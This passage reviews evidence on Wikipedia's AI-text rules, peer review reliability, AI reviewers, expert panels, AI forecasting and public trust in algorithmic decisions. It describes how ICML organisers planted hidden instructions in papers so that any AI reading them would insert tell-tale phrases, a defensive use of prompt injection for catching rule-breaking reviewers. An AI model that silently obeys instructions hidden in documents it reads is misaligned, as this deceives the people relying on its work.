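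In November 2025, English Wikipedia's rule on AI-generated text covered only new articles that a model had written from scratch (Willison, 2025). On March 20, 2026, volunteers extended it to all article text, with exceptions for translation and for light corrections to a contributor's own writing. The rule includes a warning that even when making those corrections, a model may change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it (Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

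Wikipedia justifies its guideline on writing articles with large language models on the grounds that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". This reflects experience. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff who train new contributors found more and more text with signs of AI authorship in 2025, and checked citations to make sure the sources existed. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about generated text were overwhelming volunteers by the time of the ban. But "often" is not an error rate, and it doesn't show that people's own writing breaks the policies less. The policies are also partly about process, since a true sentence breaks them if no reliable source supports it.

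Another reason is that generated text makes work for other people. Wikipedia's page on large language models cites an informal understanding that contributors take enough care that others needn't clean up after them. Volunteers can undo ordinary vandalism with a click, but they may need hours to check a fluent article with 30 citations that a model wrote in a minute. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles in early March. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told him that an AI agent can run "wild 24 hours per day".

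This objection could hold even if models made fewer mistakes than people. If volunteers write 100 articles and 10% are bad, they have 10 to repair. If an agent writes 5,000 and only 2% are bad, the volunteers have 100 to repair and may have to check all 5,000 to find them. Software that checked citations reliably would weaken the objection.

It would not satisfy volunteers who value human authorship for its own sake. One influential editor, Barkeep49, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write their content. The volunteers object to letting a model write the claims, not to machines in general. Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that bots were already making about 16% of English Wikipedia's edits by 2009, mostly on narrow tasks such as undoing vandalism. Both rules allow other uses of a model, such as asking it to find a source that the volunteer then reads before writing the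 sentence herself.

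## Peer review and expert panels

Wikipedia's volunteers must use reliable published sources. On scientific subjects, these are mostly peer-reviewed journals and conferences, where other researchers judge a paper before it is published. When a government needs an answer that isn't in any paper, it often convenes a panel of experts. Both procedures are widely respected, but researchers have tested only parts of them against correct answers.

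### Two committees judging the same papers

Some of the best-known tests of peer review come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives. Cortes and Lawrence chaired its program in 2014 and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. With different reviewers, about half the accepted papers would have been different.

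*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 77% under random selection. Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement. But the committees agreed even less about the best work. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, with only three in common.

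If each paper either deserved acceptance or didn't, exactly one of the two committees was wrong in each of the 203 disagreements, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%. It could be much higher, because the experiment can't detect mistakes that both committees made. For example, Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees that both chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but choose badly.

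There may be no right answer about how good some papers are. After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Authors are no more consistent than reviewers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time.

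Later citations offer a rough outside check on reviewers' scores. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of accepted papers and how often other researchers had cited them. Among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence more than truth, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to find. Still, their conclusion contradicts the assumption employers make when they treat acceptance at a top conference as proof of excellent work.

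### Errors planted in manuscripts

Researchers have tested whether reviewers notice mistakes by adding some to papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the medical journal *BMJ* added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to the journal's reviewers, who on average commented on two. In a larger study, published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three reports of medical trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* states that 607 reviewers took part. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine errors, depending on the paper.

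A journal usually asks two or three people to review a paper, but the extra reviewers add little if they all miss the same errors. Suppose a paper has nine errors and each reviewer finds 30% of them on average. If the errors are equally hard to spot and the reviewers work independently, three reviewers will together find 9 × (1 − 0.7³), or about six. If instead each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of three easy errors and no chance of catching the other six, the average reviewer still finds 2.7 errors, but three reviewers together find only about three. To judge how much the extra reviewers help, readers would need to know which errors each one missed, as well as how many.

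Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though the results varied widely between studies. Reviewers also miss genuine flaws, not just planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in how a set of real trials reported their methods and results.

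A reader of a medical journal therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers have caught any particular mistake. Review may still be useful, because a reviewer who finds three serious errors out of nine may already have reason to reject the paper. These experiments also don't measure the extra care that authors may take when they expect a hostile reader.

### Whether to review papers before publication

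The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright, in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), argue that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Scientists would post their work online when they thought it was ready, and colleagues would criticise it afterwards. Results would reach other scientists sooner, and researchers would spend less time writing referee reports and revising papers to please particular journals. Heesen and Bright find little evidence that prepublication review filters out bad papers well enough to justify the delay and effort. They conclude that ending it would have good or neutral effects on science, where they think the evidence allows a judgement.

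With Marcus Arvan, they later added an argument about the number of reviewers. If each reviewer judges a paper correctly 70% of the time and all judge independently, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time and a majority of 15 about 95%. A journal can't recruit 15 reviewers for every paper, but a paper posted online might attract that many. But a famous laboratory's paper might attract hundreds of critics while an unknown student's attracts none. Journals at least promise everyone a few readers, and many hide the authors' names from reviewers.

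The best argument for keeping review is that people outside a field need even a weak filter. Suppose half of 1,000 papers contain a serious mistake, and a journal accepts 40% of the sound papers and 15% of the flawed ones. Its readers will see 200 sound papers and 75 flawed ones, so 73% of what they read is sound instead of 50%. A doctor in another specialty needs that filtering, even if a specialist may not. Review filters less effectively than this example suggests, since many rejected papers appear elsewhere, but a reader can still learn something from where a paper was published.

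Heesen and Bright are more convincing about what scientists owe each other than about what everyone else can rely on. Physicists and mathematicians already read new work before a journal accepts it, and they can judge it for themselves. The need for a filter is also growing, because AI has made papers much easier to write. Submissions to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

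### AI systems as reviewers

Conferences with that many submissions are short of reviewers, and several have tested AI. ICLR, a third machine-learning conference, started cautiously with a system that commented on the reviewers' work. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of its 2025 reviews. Their system checked these for vague criticisms, misunderstandings and rude remarks, and sent the reviewers private suggestions. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though all the cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others,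 a difference that could be due to chance.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a general AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores and replaced no human reviewers. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and made more technical errors. Among committee members, 49.4% said the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught, and 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

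Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on 783 planted errors. It found 63.9% of them, while a model given a single simple prompt found 42.9%. The system found about 76% of the errors in evaluations and in technical content, its best categories, and 45% of those concerning a paper's significance, its worst. The *BMJ* reviewers' 30% is much lower, but the results aren't directly comparable because the papers and errors were different. A language model also wrote the errors, and another decided whether the review had caught them. A fairer comparison would give the same flawed papers to people and to AI systems. A little evidence of this kind comes from another machine-learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4, now a very old model, could identify certain flaws.

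*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that result in its survey of earlier work. The team also ran its own trial at ICML in 2026, randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. Scores and decisions were almost the same under both policies, with 27.0% of papers accepted under the ban and 26.5% under the looser policy.

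Many reviewers ignored the rules, so the trial is better evidence about policies than about AI. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted to something it forbade. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers under the ban, telling any AI that read them to include two particular phrases in its output. This caught 398 people who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected 497 of their papers. Software for detecting AI-written text labelled only about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written. Such software makes mistakes, but authors who had asked for reviews without AI often may not have got them.

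These trials counted revisions and asked people which reviews they liked, but did not measure whether conferences made better decisions. People also like long reviews. At ICML, committee members rated reviews written under the looser rule slightly higher, but half the difference disappeared once Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. The trial NeurIPS designed for 2026, in which some reviewers could consult a language model, also relies on committee members' assessments of the reviews.

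*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. King and Worthington took 124 papers from a service that pays carefully chosen scholars to comment on drafts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. A model from another company preferred the AI reviews on every criterion, and former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred them. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones. These results seem to contradict the AAAI survey, but the model was newer and the survey recorded respondents' impressions. King and Worthington acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the reviews improved the papers. Their result is good evidence that an author who wants useful comments should ask an AI system, but weaker evidence about who should decide what a journal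 publishes.

AI systems disagree on that decision even more than committees do. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six models rate the same 150 papers. Four of them rated between 80% and 99% of the papers at least a weak accept, while the other two rated only 7% and 17% that highly. A conference could correct for this by accepting each model's highest-rated quarter, but the models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. Some models also grade the same work differently from one run to the next. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tested AI judges on research submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade on all four runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

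An AI reviewer's accuracy is also hard to interpret. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reports that its AI reviewers were close to 70% accurate on decisions to accept or reject papers, measured against a human committee's decisions. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second human committee would have scored 77% by the same measure. *PaperScorer* (2026) used citations instead and found that its system predicted them about as well as human scores did, with a correlation of about 0.25. AI reviewers may therefore soon match human committees, or may already do so, but human committees don't do this task very well.

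Using one good model at every conference would make decisions more consistent, but this could be a mistake. If three conferences have independent committees, each with an even chance of accepting a sound but unusual paper, at least one will accept it 87.5% of the time. If all three use the same model and it gives such papers low scores, all three will reject the paper. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argued that some variation among human reviewers can keep them from always rejecting the same kind of paper.

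### Cooke's panels, which weight experts by their record

Governments often have to act before research has settled a question. They may need to know how likely a volcano is to erupt or how far the sea will rise, and the experts they consult give different answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a way of combining these answers that he calls the classical model. Before using the experts' opinions, an analyst asks them about ten or more quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

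These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are right, then in the long run 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Cooke measures how far the observed shares *s* are from the promised shares *p* with the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bins. Her calibration score is the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would miss by at least this much through bad luck. (Statisticians get it by comparing 2*N* times the sum, for *N* questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

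An expert could earn a high calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness. This score is the sum over all bins of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the whole plausible range that a bin covers. An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her informativeness score.

Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate ten percentages, and that any value from 0 to 100 is plausible. Ana typically answers 20, 50 and 80, and Ben 40, 50 and 60. Her informativeness is 0.23 and his is 1.15, about five times as high, because his ranges are a third as wide. Of the ten true values, one falls below Ana's range, four in its lower half, five in its upper half and none above it. Her sum is 0.075. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives 1.5, which corresponds to a calibration score of 0.68. Ben's weight depends on how often the truth falls outside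 his range, which should happen once in ten questions.

| True values outside Ben's range | Ben's calibration score | Ben's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.31 | 70% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 43% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1% |

If Ben misses three of the ten questions, he gets most of the weight, because his answers are more informative and ten questions are too few to tell overconfidence from bad luck. If he misses six, he gets almost none. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the two experts' probabilities. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that a drug combination harms more patients than the regulator allows, and Ben thinks there is a 5% chance. The panel's answer is then 27.5% with equal weights, and 49% with Cooke's weights if Ben missed six questions.

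Analysts also exclude experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that makes the panel do best on the questions with known answers, so it is unfair to test the panel on those same questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 panels in 2017. When they set and tested the weights on the same questions, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 panels. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, Cooke's weights did better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times. Cooke's weights produced combined answers that were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke invented the method, though the scores follow fixed rules and other people can recalculate them.

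The method also assumes that people who are good at the test questions are good at the real ones. This is plausible when both concern next year's eruptions, for example, but much less certain when the panel has to judge what an ice sheet will do by 2300.

### Delphi and the IPCC

Most expert panels choose their members by reputation, without testing them, and rely on procedure to prevent the errors that groups tend to make. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps members anonymous so that nobody defers to the most senior person. Each member answers alone, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and often the reasons, and members may then revise their answers. They repeat these steps until the answers largely stop changing.

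Delphi has a modest record of success. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of their members' first answers in 12 studies and lost in two. Delphi groups also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one. But there was no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. Many of these experiments used students answering almanac questions, so they are weak evidence about a panel of cardiologists. Agreement in the last round is also weak evidence that the answer is right, since seeing what the others think can make members converge.

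The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies heavily on procedure. Governments and observer organisations nominate its authors, and its officials choose among them, taking into account expertise, region and gender. Authors disclose conflicts of interest. Outside experts comment on the first draft, governments and experts comment on the second, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries, who had to respond to 78,007 comments.

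This procedure has most of the parts of process legitimacy, and it meets Longino's demand for public forums where critics can be heard, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the criticism. The IPCC's 2007 report included a claim, with no scientific basis, that glaciers in the Himalayas could disappear by 2035. A reviewer had questioned the passage, but the authors left it in. The IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010, after outsiders publicised it, and governments then commissioned an independent review of its procedures.

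Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later supplied part of a track record by comparing 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed temperatures. Four of the projections came from IPCC reports. Ten of the 17 matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for wrong assumptions about emissions, which climate scientists don't claim to predict. These results are good evidence for climate models and some evidence for the panel that relied on them. They don't show that balanced membership or 78,007 comments made the reports more accurate, because there is no similar panel without those features to compare with the IPCC. Some of those features probably matter more for getting nearly 200 governments to accept the reports' conclusions.

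The two designs can be combined. In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated how much melting ice sheets might raise sea levels. For processes too poorly understood to model with confidence, it drew partly on a study that used Cooke's weights.

### Whether status predicts accuracy

Choosing panel members by reputation may not select the most accurate experts. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked groups of experts to predict how well they and their colleagues would do on questions in their field, then had them answer the questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, and they tended to expect more of people with more qualifications and experience. But these expectations were a poor guide to actual performance.

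This is a problem for Goldman's novice, who was supposed to learn something about an expert from other experts' opinions. She still has reason to consider qualifications, because the comparison was only among people with some expertise. But when everyone on a panel is qualified, there is little reason to give the most famous member the final say. Burgman and colleagues recommended broader groups, structured questions and feedback on performance.

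### Answering for the process or for the result

A panel can also hold its members to account, either for how they reached their judgements or for whether they were right. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the psychological research mostly favoured accountability for how judgements were reached. People who expected to explain their reasoning tended to weigh the evidence more evenly, while those who expected to answer for results were more likely to stick with a failing plan to justify what they had already spent on it. Accountability improved thinking mainly when people knew of it before they had made up their minds, and when the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and had not revealed its opinion. People who knew what the audience thought often just told it what it wanted to hear.

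Most of those experiments were short, and participants rarely learned how their judgements turned out. In 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, published a longer one. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Forecasters who had to answer for something were more accurate than those who didn't. Those who answered for results did better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time, presumably because they could learn from each outcome.

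Forecasters who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge than those who answered for their results, and their written explanations made readers more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the reasoning group and better at sharing knowledge than the results group. So a body whose experts get regular feedback should score them and also ask for their reasons. A body that must wait decades for feedback, as the IPCC must for much of its work, can score very little and has to rely more on Lerner and Tetlock's advice about choosing the audience.

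### Forecasting, where AI has a public record

Forecasting tournaments score people on results, and AI systems now enter them. Organisers on the website Metaculus publish a question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the rules for deciding the answer. People and AI systems state probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, so no model can have memorised it. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes how the site scores and ranks models as the questions resolve.

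Bots may enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular contest for people, but can't win prizes. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus-run bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed bots in first, fourth and fifth place on August 20, 2026. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026), the first time an AI had won.

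Winning one contest takes luck as well as skill, and when many bots enter, one is likely to be lucky, so a comparison between teams is more informative. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. On this scale, a one-point lead means roughly that one side gave 1% more probability to what happened, such as 50.5% instead of 50%. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

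The summer result is a statistical tie. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies the true gap could be about six points in either direction. If the professionals are 0.26 points better, it would take nearly 600 times as many questions to show it by the usual statistical standard. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

The bots' results are also relevant to Cooke's idea. A team of all 274 bots, with no selection by record, trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, while the ten best bots trailed by only 0.26. Part of the ten's advantage may be luck, if Metaculus picked them by how they finished, as it did in the spring. But the gap of nearly 12 points is large enough to suggest that averaging is a bad way to combine forecasters when many of them are poor.

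A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the market's price. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. On those questions, someone who wants a probability could look up the market price instead. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a score means little without comparisons like these, because it depends on how hard the questions were.

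Forecasting tournaments give a person who asks one of these bots about next month's inflation better evidence of its accuracy than she has for almost any human adviser. She has much less evidence if she asks whether a new drug will be safe in 20 years, because the tournaments mostly cover events that resolve within months.

Few fields could copy Metaculus easily. Its questions resolve soon and publicly, under rules everyone has seen, and all competitors answer the same ones. A conference that rejects a paper may never learn whether it was wrong, and its chairs would disagree about what counts as wrong. Some advice also changes the outcome that would have tested it. If a patient heeds a doctor's warning not to combine two drugs, the doctor won't find out what the combination would have done. Tracking accuracy also costs money, and well-regarded institutions have little reason to pay for a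 test that might embarrass them. NeurIPS had to recruit twice the usual number of reviewers for every paper in its experiment.

Some track records are missing only because nobody writes the predictions down. Hospitals already know which patients come back within 30 days. If doctors and an AI system each recorded the probability that a patient would return when that patient went home, the hospital could score their predictions within a few months. It would have to leave out cases in which someone had acted on a prediction.

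## What leads people to accept AI decisions and answers

If a hospital scored its AI system's predictions and found them better than its doctors', it would still have to get doctors and patients to act on them. Perceived legitimacy is whether people regard a source or decision as legitimate. Researchers can measure it with surveys, but a high rating doesn't show that a system is accurate or well run.

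Perceived legitimacy still matters to anyone who deploys a system. If doctors ignore a more accurate system, their patients don't benefit from it, and patients who think an insurer's decisions are illegitimate may complain, sue or leave. Too much acceptance is also dangerous. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 patients' claims but reverses each refusal if the patient appeals. If half the patients appeal, 50 mistakes remain, but if the procedure looks so trustworthy that only ten appeal, 90 remain.

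### Accepting an unwelcome ruling

The best-known research on acceptance is about police and courts. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. He found that people who thought the authorities had acted fairly were more willing to accept their decisions and obey the law, even when they had lost. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) identifies the two factors that matter most in this research as how officials reach a decision, including whether they are neutral and try to be accurate, and whether they treat people with respect, which may show people where they stand in their community. Later work by Tyler and Justin Sevier found that fair procedures seem legitimate partly because they lead to more accurate outcomes.

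Other researchers think outcomes matter more than Tyler's work suggests. Waldman and Martin cite several studies in which people who disagreed with a court's decision tended to see the court as less legitimate. Tyler's finding may also not apply to AI systems, because a defendant can see whether a judge is listening, but a patient can't watch anyone consider a claim that a program rejects.

### Nine surveys about companies' decisions

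Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 US respondents. Each respondent rated 20 to 30 short invented cases. In all but one survey, a computer program chose someone's ads or songs, took down a video, hired for a job or decided an insurance claim. Respondents moved a slider to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate", which gave a score from −100 to +100.

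When the cases described only the decision and its outcome, a bad outcome lowered the rating by about 44 points. The drop was larger for ads and songs (from 50 to −9) than for jobs and insurance (from 23 to −3). Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect trivial decisions to go right. Another possible reason is that some bad outcomes were clearer mistakes than others. A program that plays songs unlike those the listener enjoys has plainly made a mistake, while a grocery store that turns down an applicant may have been right to do so. If so, respondents gave lower ratings partly because of errors, which a track record measures.

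Four of the surveys also mentioned a safeguard. The table shows how many points each safeguard added or subtracted compared with only telling people that a program had made the decision. Differences in parentheses could easily be due to chance.

| What the cases also mentioned | Right of appeal | Yearly outside audit | Human overseer | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +4.5 | −3.0 | −6.5 | −6.6 |
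| Outcome | +8.3 | +3.0 | (−0.4) | −4.6 |
| Race or day of the week | (+1.1) | (+1.4) | (−2.8) | (−1.8) |
| Outcome, and race or day of the week | (+1.7) | (+2.2) | (+0.3) | (−2.0) |

Only the right of appeal clearly helped, and it helped most after bad outcomes. The average rating for bad outcomes was −4 in the survey without safeguards and 18 in cases with an appeal, while the average for good outcomes rose only from 33 to 36. Impact assessments, in which a company examines its system's effects on fairness and privacy, never helped and twice lowered ratings.

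Appeals made no significant difference in the two surveys where some decisions depended partly on race or the day of the week. Scores were 40 to 47 points lower when the program used race than when it used a person's online activity, and 23 to 35 points lower when it used the day of the week. Neither a good outcome nor an appeal made up for this. When the program had used race, scores averaged −34 even with a good outcome, and −25 with a good outcome and an appeal.

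The remaining survey described decisions made by people, with the same outcomes and improper reasons. Respondents rated these decisions −17 on average, compared with −21 for a computer program's, so they seem to have objected mainly to the outcomes and reasons, not to the machine.

Martin and Waldman conclude that lawmakers should consider limiting what information algorithms may use instead of relying on procedural safeguards. But respondents could object to the use of race only because the case mentioned it. A real applicant seldom learns what information was used, so a company that hid its use of race would face no penalty. Openness lets people object in this way, even if they give a company little credit for an audit or an assessment.

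Tyler's interviewees described their own experiences, but these respondents judged strangers' cases, at two or three a minute, for less than two dollars. They read one line saying that an appeal was available. People who had lost a claim and appealed might value the appeal far more if they had received a careful reply, or less if they had received a form letter.

### Public decisions and human overseers

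The same two researchers' study of public decisions covered potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole. Each case included an error rate between 10% and 50%. The average rating of a computer program's decisions fell from 18 at the lowest error rate to −26 at the highest, or about 11 points for every ten percentage points of error. Ratings of decisions made by people fell faster, by about 15 points for every ten.

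Compared with notice alone, hiring a professional to oversee the program raised its rating by 11 points, while having neither notice nor an overseer lowered it by 23. The difference between having an overseer and having no safeguards was therefore 34 points, about the same as the effect of cutting the error rate by 30 percentage points. On these figures, a program that is wrong 40% of the time and has an overseer would be rated about as highly as one that is wrong 10% of the time and has no safeguards.

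That would be a terrible trade-off for patients whom the program wrongly denies care. Respondents may have assumed that the overseer would correct mistakes, but they read only that the organisation had hired one. In the surveys about companies, a similar overseer did not raise ratings and once lowered them. The difference is hard to explain, and it suggests that a safeguard that reassures people in one setting may not do so in another.

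Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied how much the human did. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of procedures for policing, school admissions and placing refugees, on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents gave the highest rating, 5.20, to a procedure in which an official always made an independent analysis as well as using the computer's. An official working alone scored 4.89 and a computer alone 4.64. Respondents preferred the combination partly because they expected it to be more accurate. But they expected the computer alone to be about as accurate as the official alone, so accuracy explains little of why they rated the computer lower. This suggests that many people hold something like the independent claim, that process matters apart from accuracy.

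But the respondents didn't demand much of the human. A procedure in which the official usually accepted the computer's assessment scored 4.84, almost the same as an official working alone. All four scores were above the middle of the scale, so most of them found even the least popular procedure acceptable.

### How people respond to a record

Most of these studies concern decisions to give people something or refuse it. Someone who is refused a job knows the outcome at once and has a reason to dislike it, but a patient who gets a false answer about two drugs may be happy with it. People's opinions of hiring algorithms are therefore a poor guide to how they treat factual answers. Experiments on advice have the advantage of measuring what people do with the advice.

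In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, people saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but some people read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, while others got no figure. People who read 90% or 95% switched more often.

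Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right in 16 of the first 20 cases. After that, the stated figure accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in how often people switched, down from about 6%. In a second experiment, the model was right in only 11 of the first 20 cases. After people learned this, whether they had read 60% or 90% made no detectable difference.

So people did consider the track record, but they may have given too much weight to the part they had just seen. Sixteen right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%, while the stated figures came from a test on 500 cases. Participants also saw a score based on an answer key, which chatbot users rarely get.

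### Following wrong advice

People who have to judge each AI answer for themselves can be misled by wrong ones. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles designed to tempt them towards a wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the chatbot when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot made people more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct answers and telling people after each puzzle whether they were right did not remove the pattern. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it uncritically.

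Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender", but it isn't always a bad policy. If the chatbot is right a share *p* of the time, access to it changes average accuracy by 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points, which is positive whenever *p* is above 37.5%. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would raise average accuracy by about 23 points. Accepting its answers uncritically would hurt people mainly on questions where it is unusually weak.

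*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The experiments were designed so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 points. When people stood to gain or lose ten cents on each answer, they consulted the AI slightly less and got more answers right, but they still rarely said they didn't know.

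These people weren't necessarily foolish. Chatbots are right about most things people ask, and the participants had no warning that this one was bad at film trivia. They also had much less at stake than the patient, ten cents rather than a kidney. But the patient has no warning either when she asks a rare question, and she might have been safer with no answer, because she would then have gone to a pharmacist.

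*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people notice bad advice from an AI system that drew on several kinds of data and was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the system's overall advice were right to follow or overrule it 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw explanations and separate advice based on each kind of data were right 66.9% of the time. The improvement came from following the system more often, not from telling its good advice from its bad advice. Someone who always followed it would have been right 75% of the time. With a system that was usually wrong, the same explanations might have made people's choices worse.

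### Disclosure, certificates and warnings

Telling people that AI was involved often lowers their trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied trust in people who use AI for their work. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss was smaller, but still present, among people who thought AI highly accurate. Trust fell more when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so disclosing it may still be the better policy.

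This research is about trust in the professor or designer rather than in the AI's answers, but labels can also affect trust in information. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), readers gave health texts by a language model an average trust score of 3.85 and texts by people 3.62. Yet labelling a text as AI-generated lowered its score by about 0.15, whether a person or the model had written it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that some ways of disclosing AI use in news articles reduced readers' trust and others didn't.

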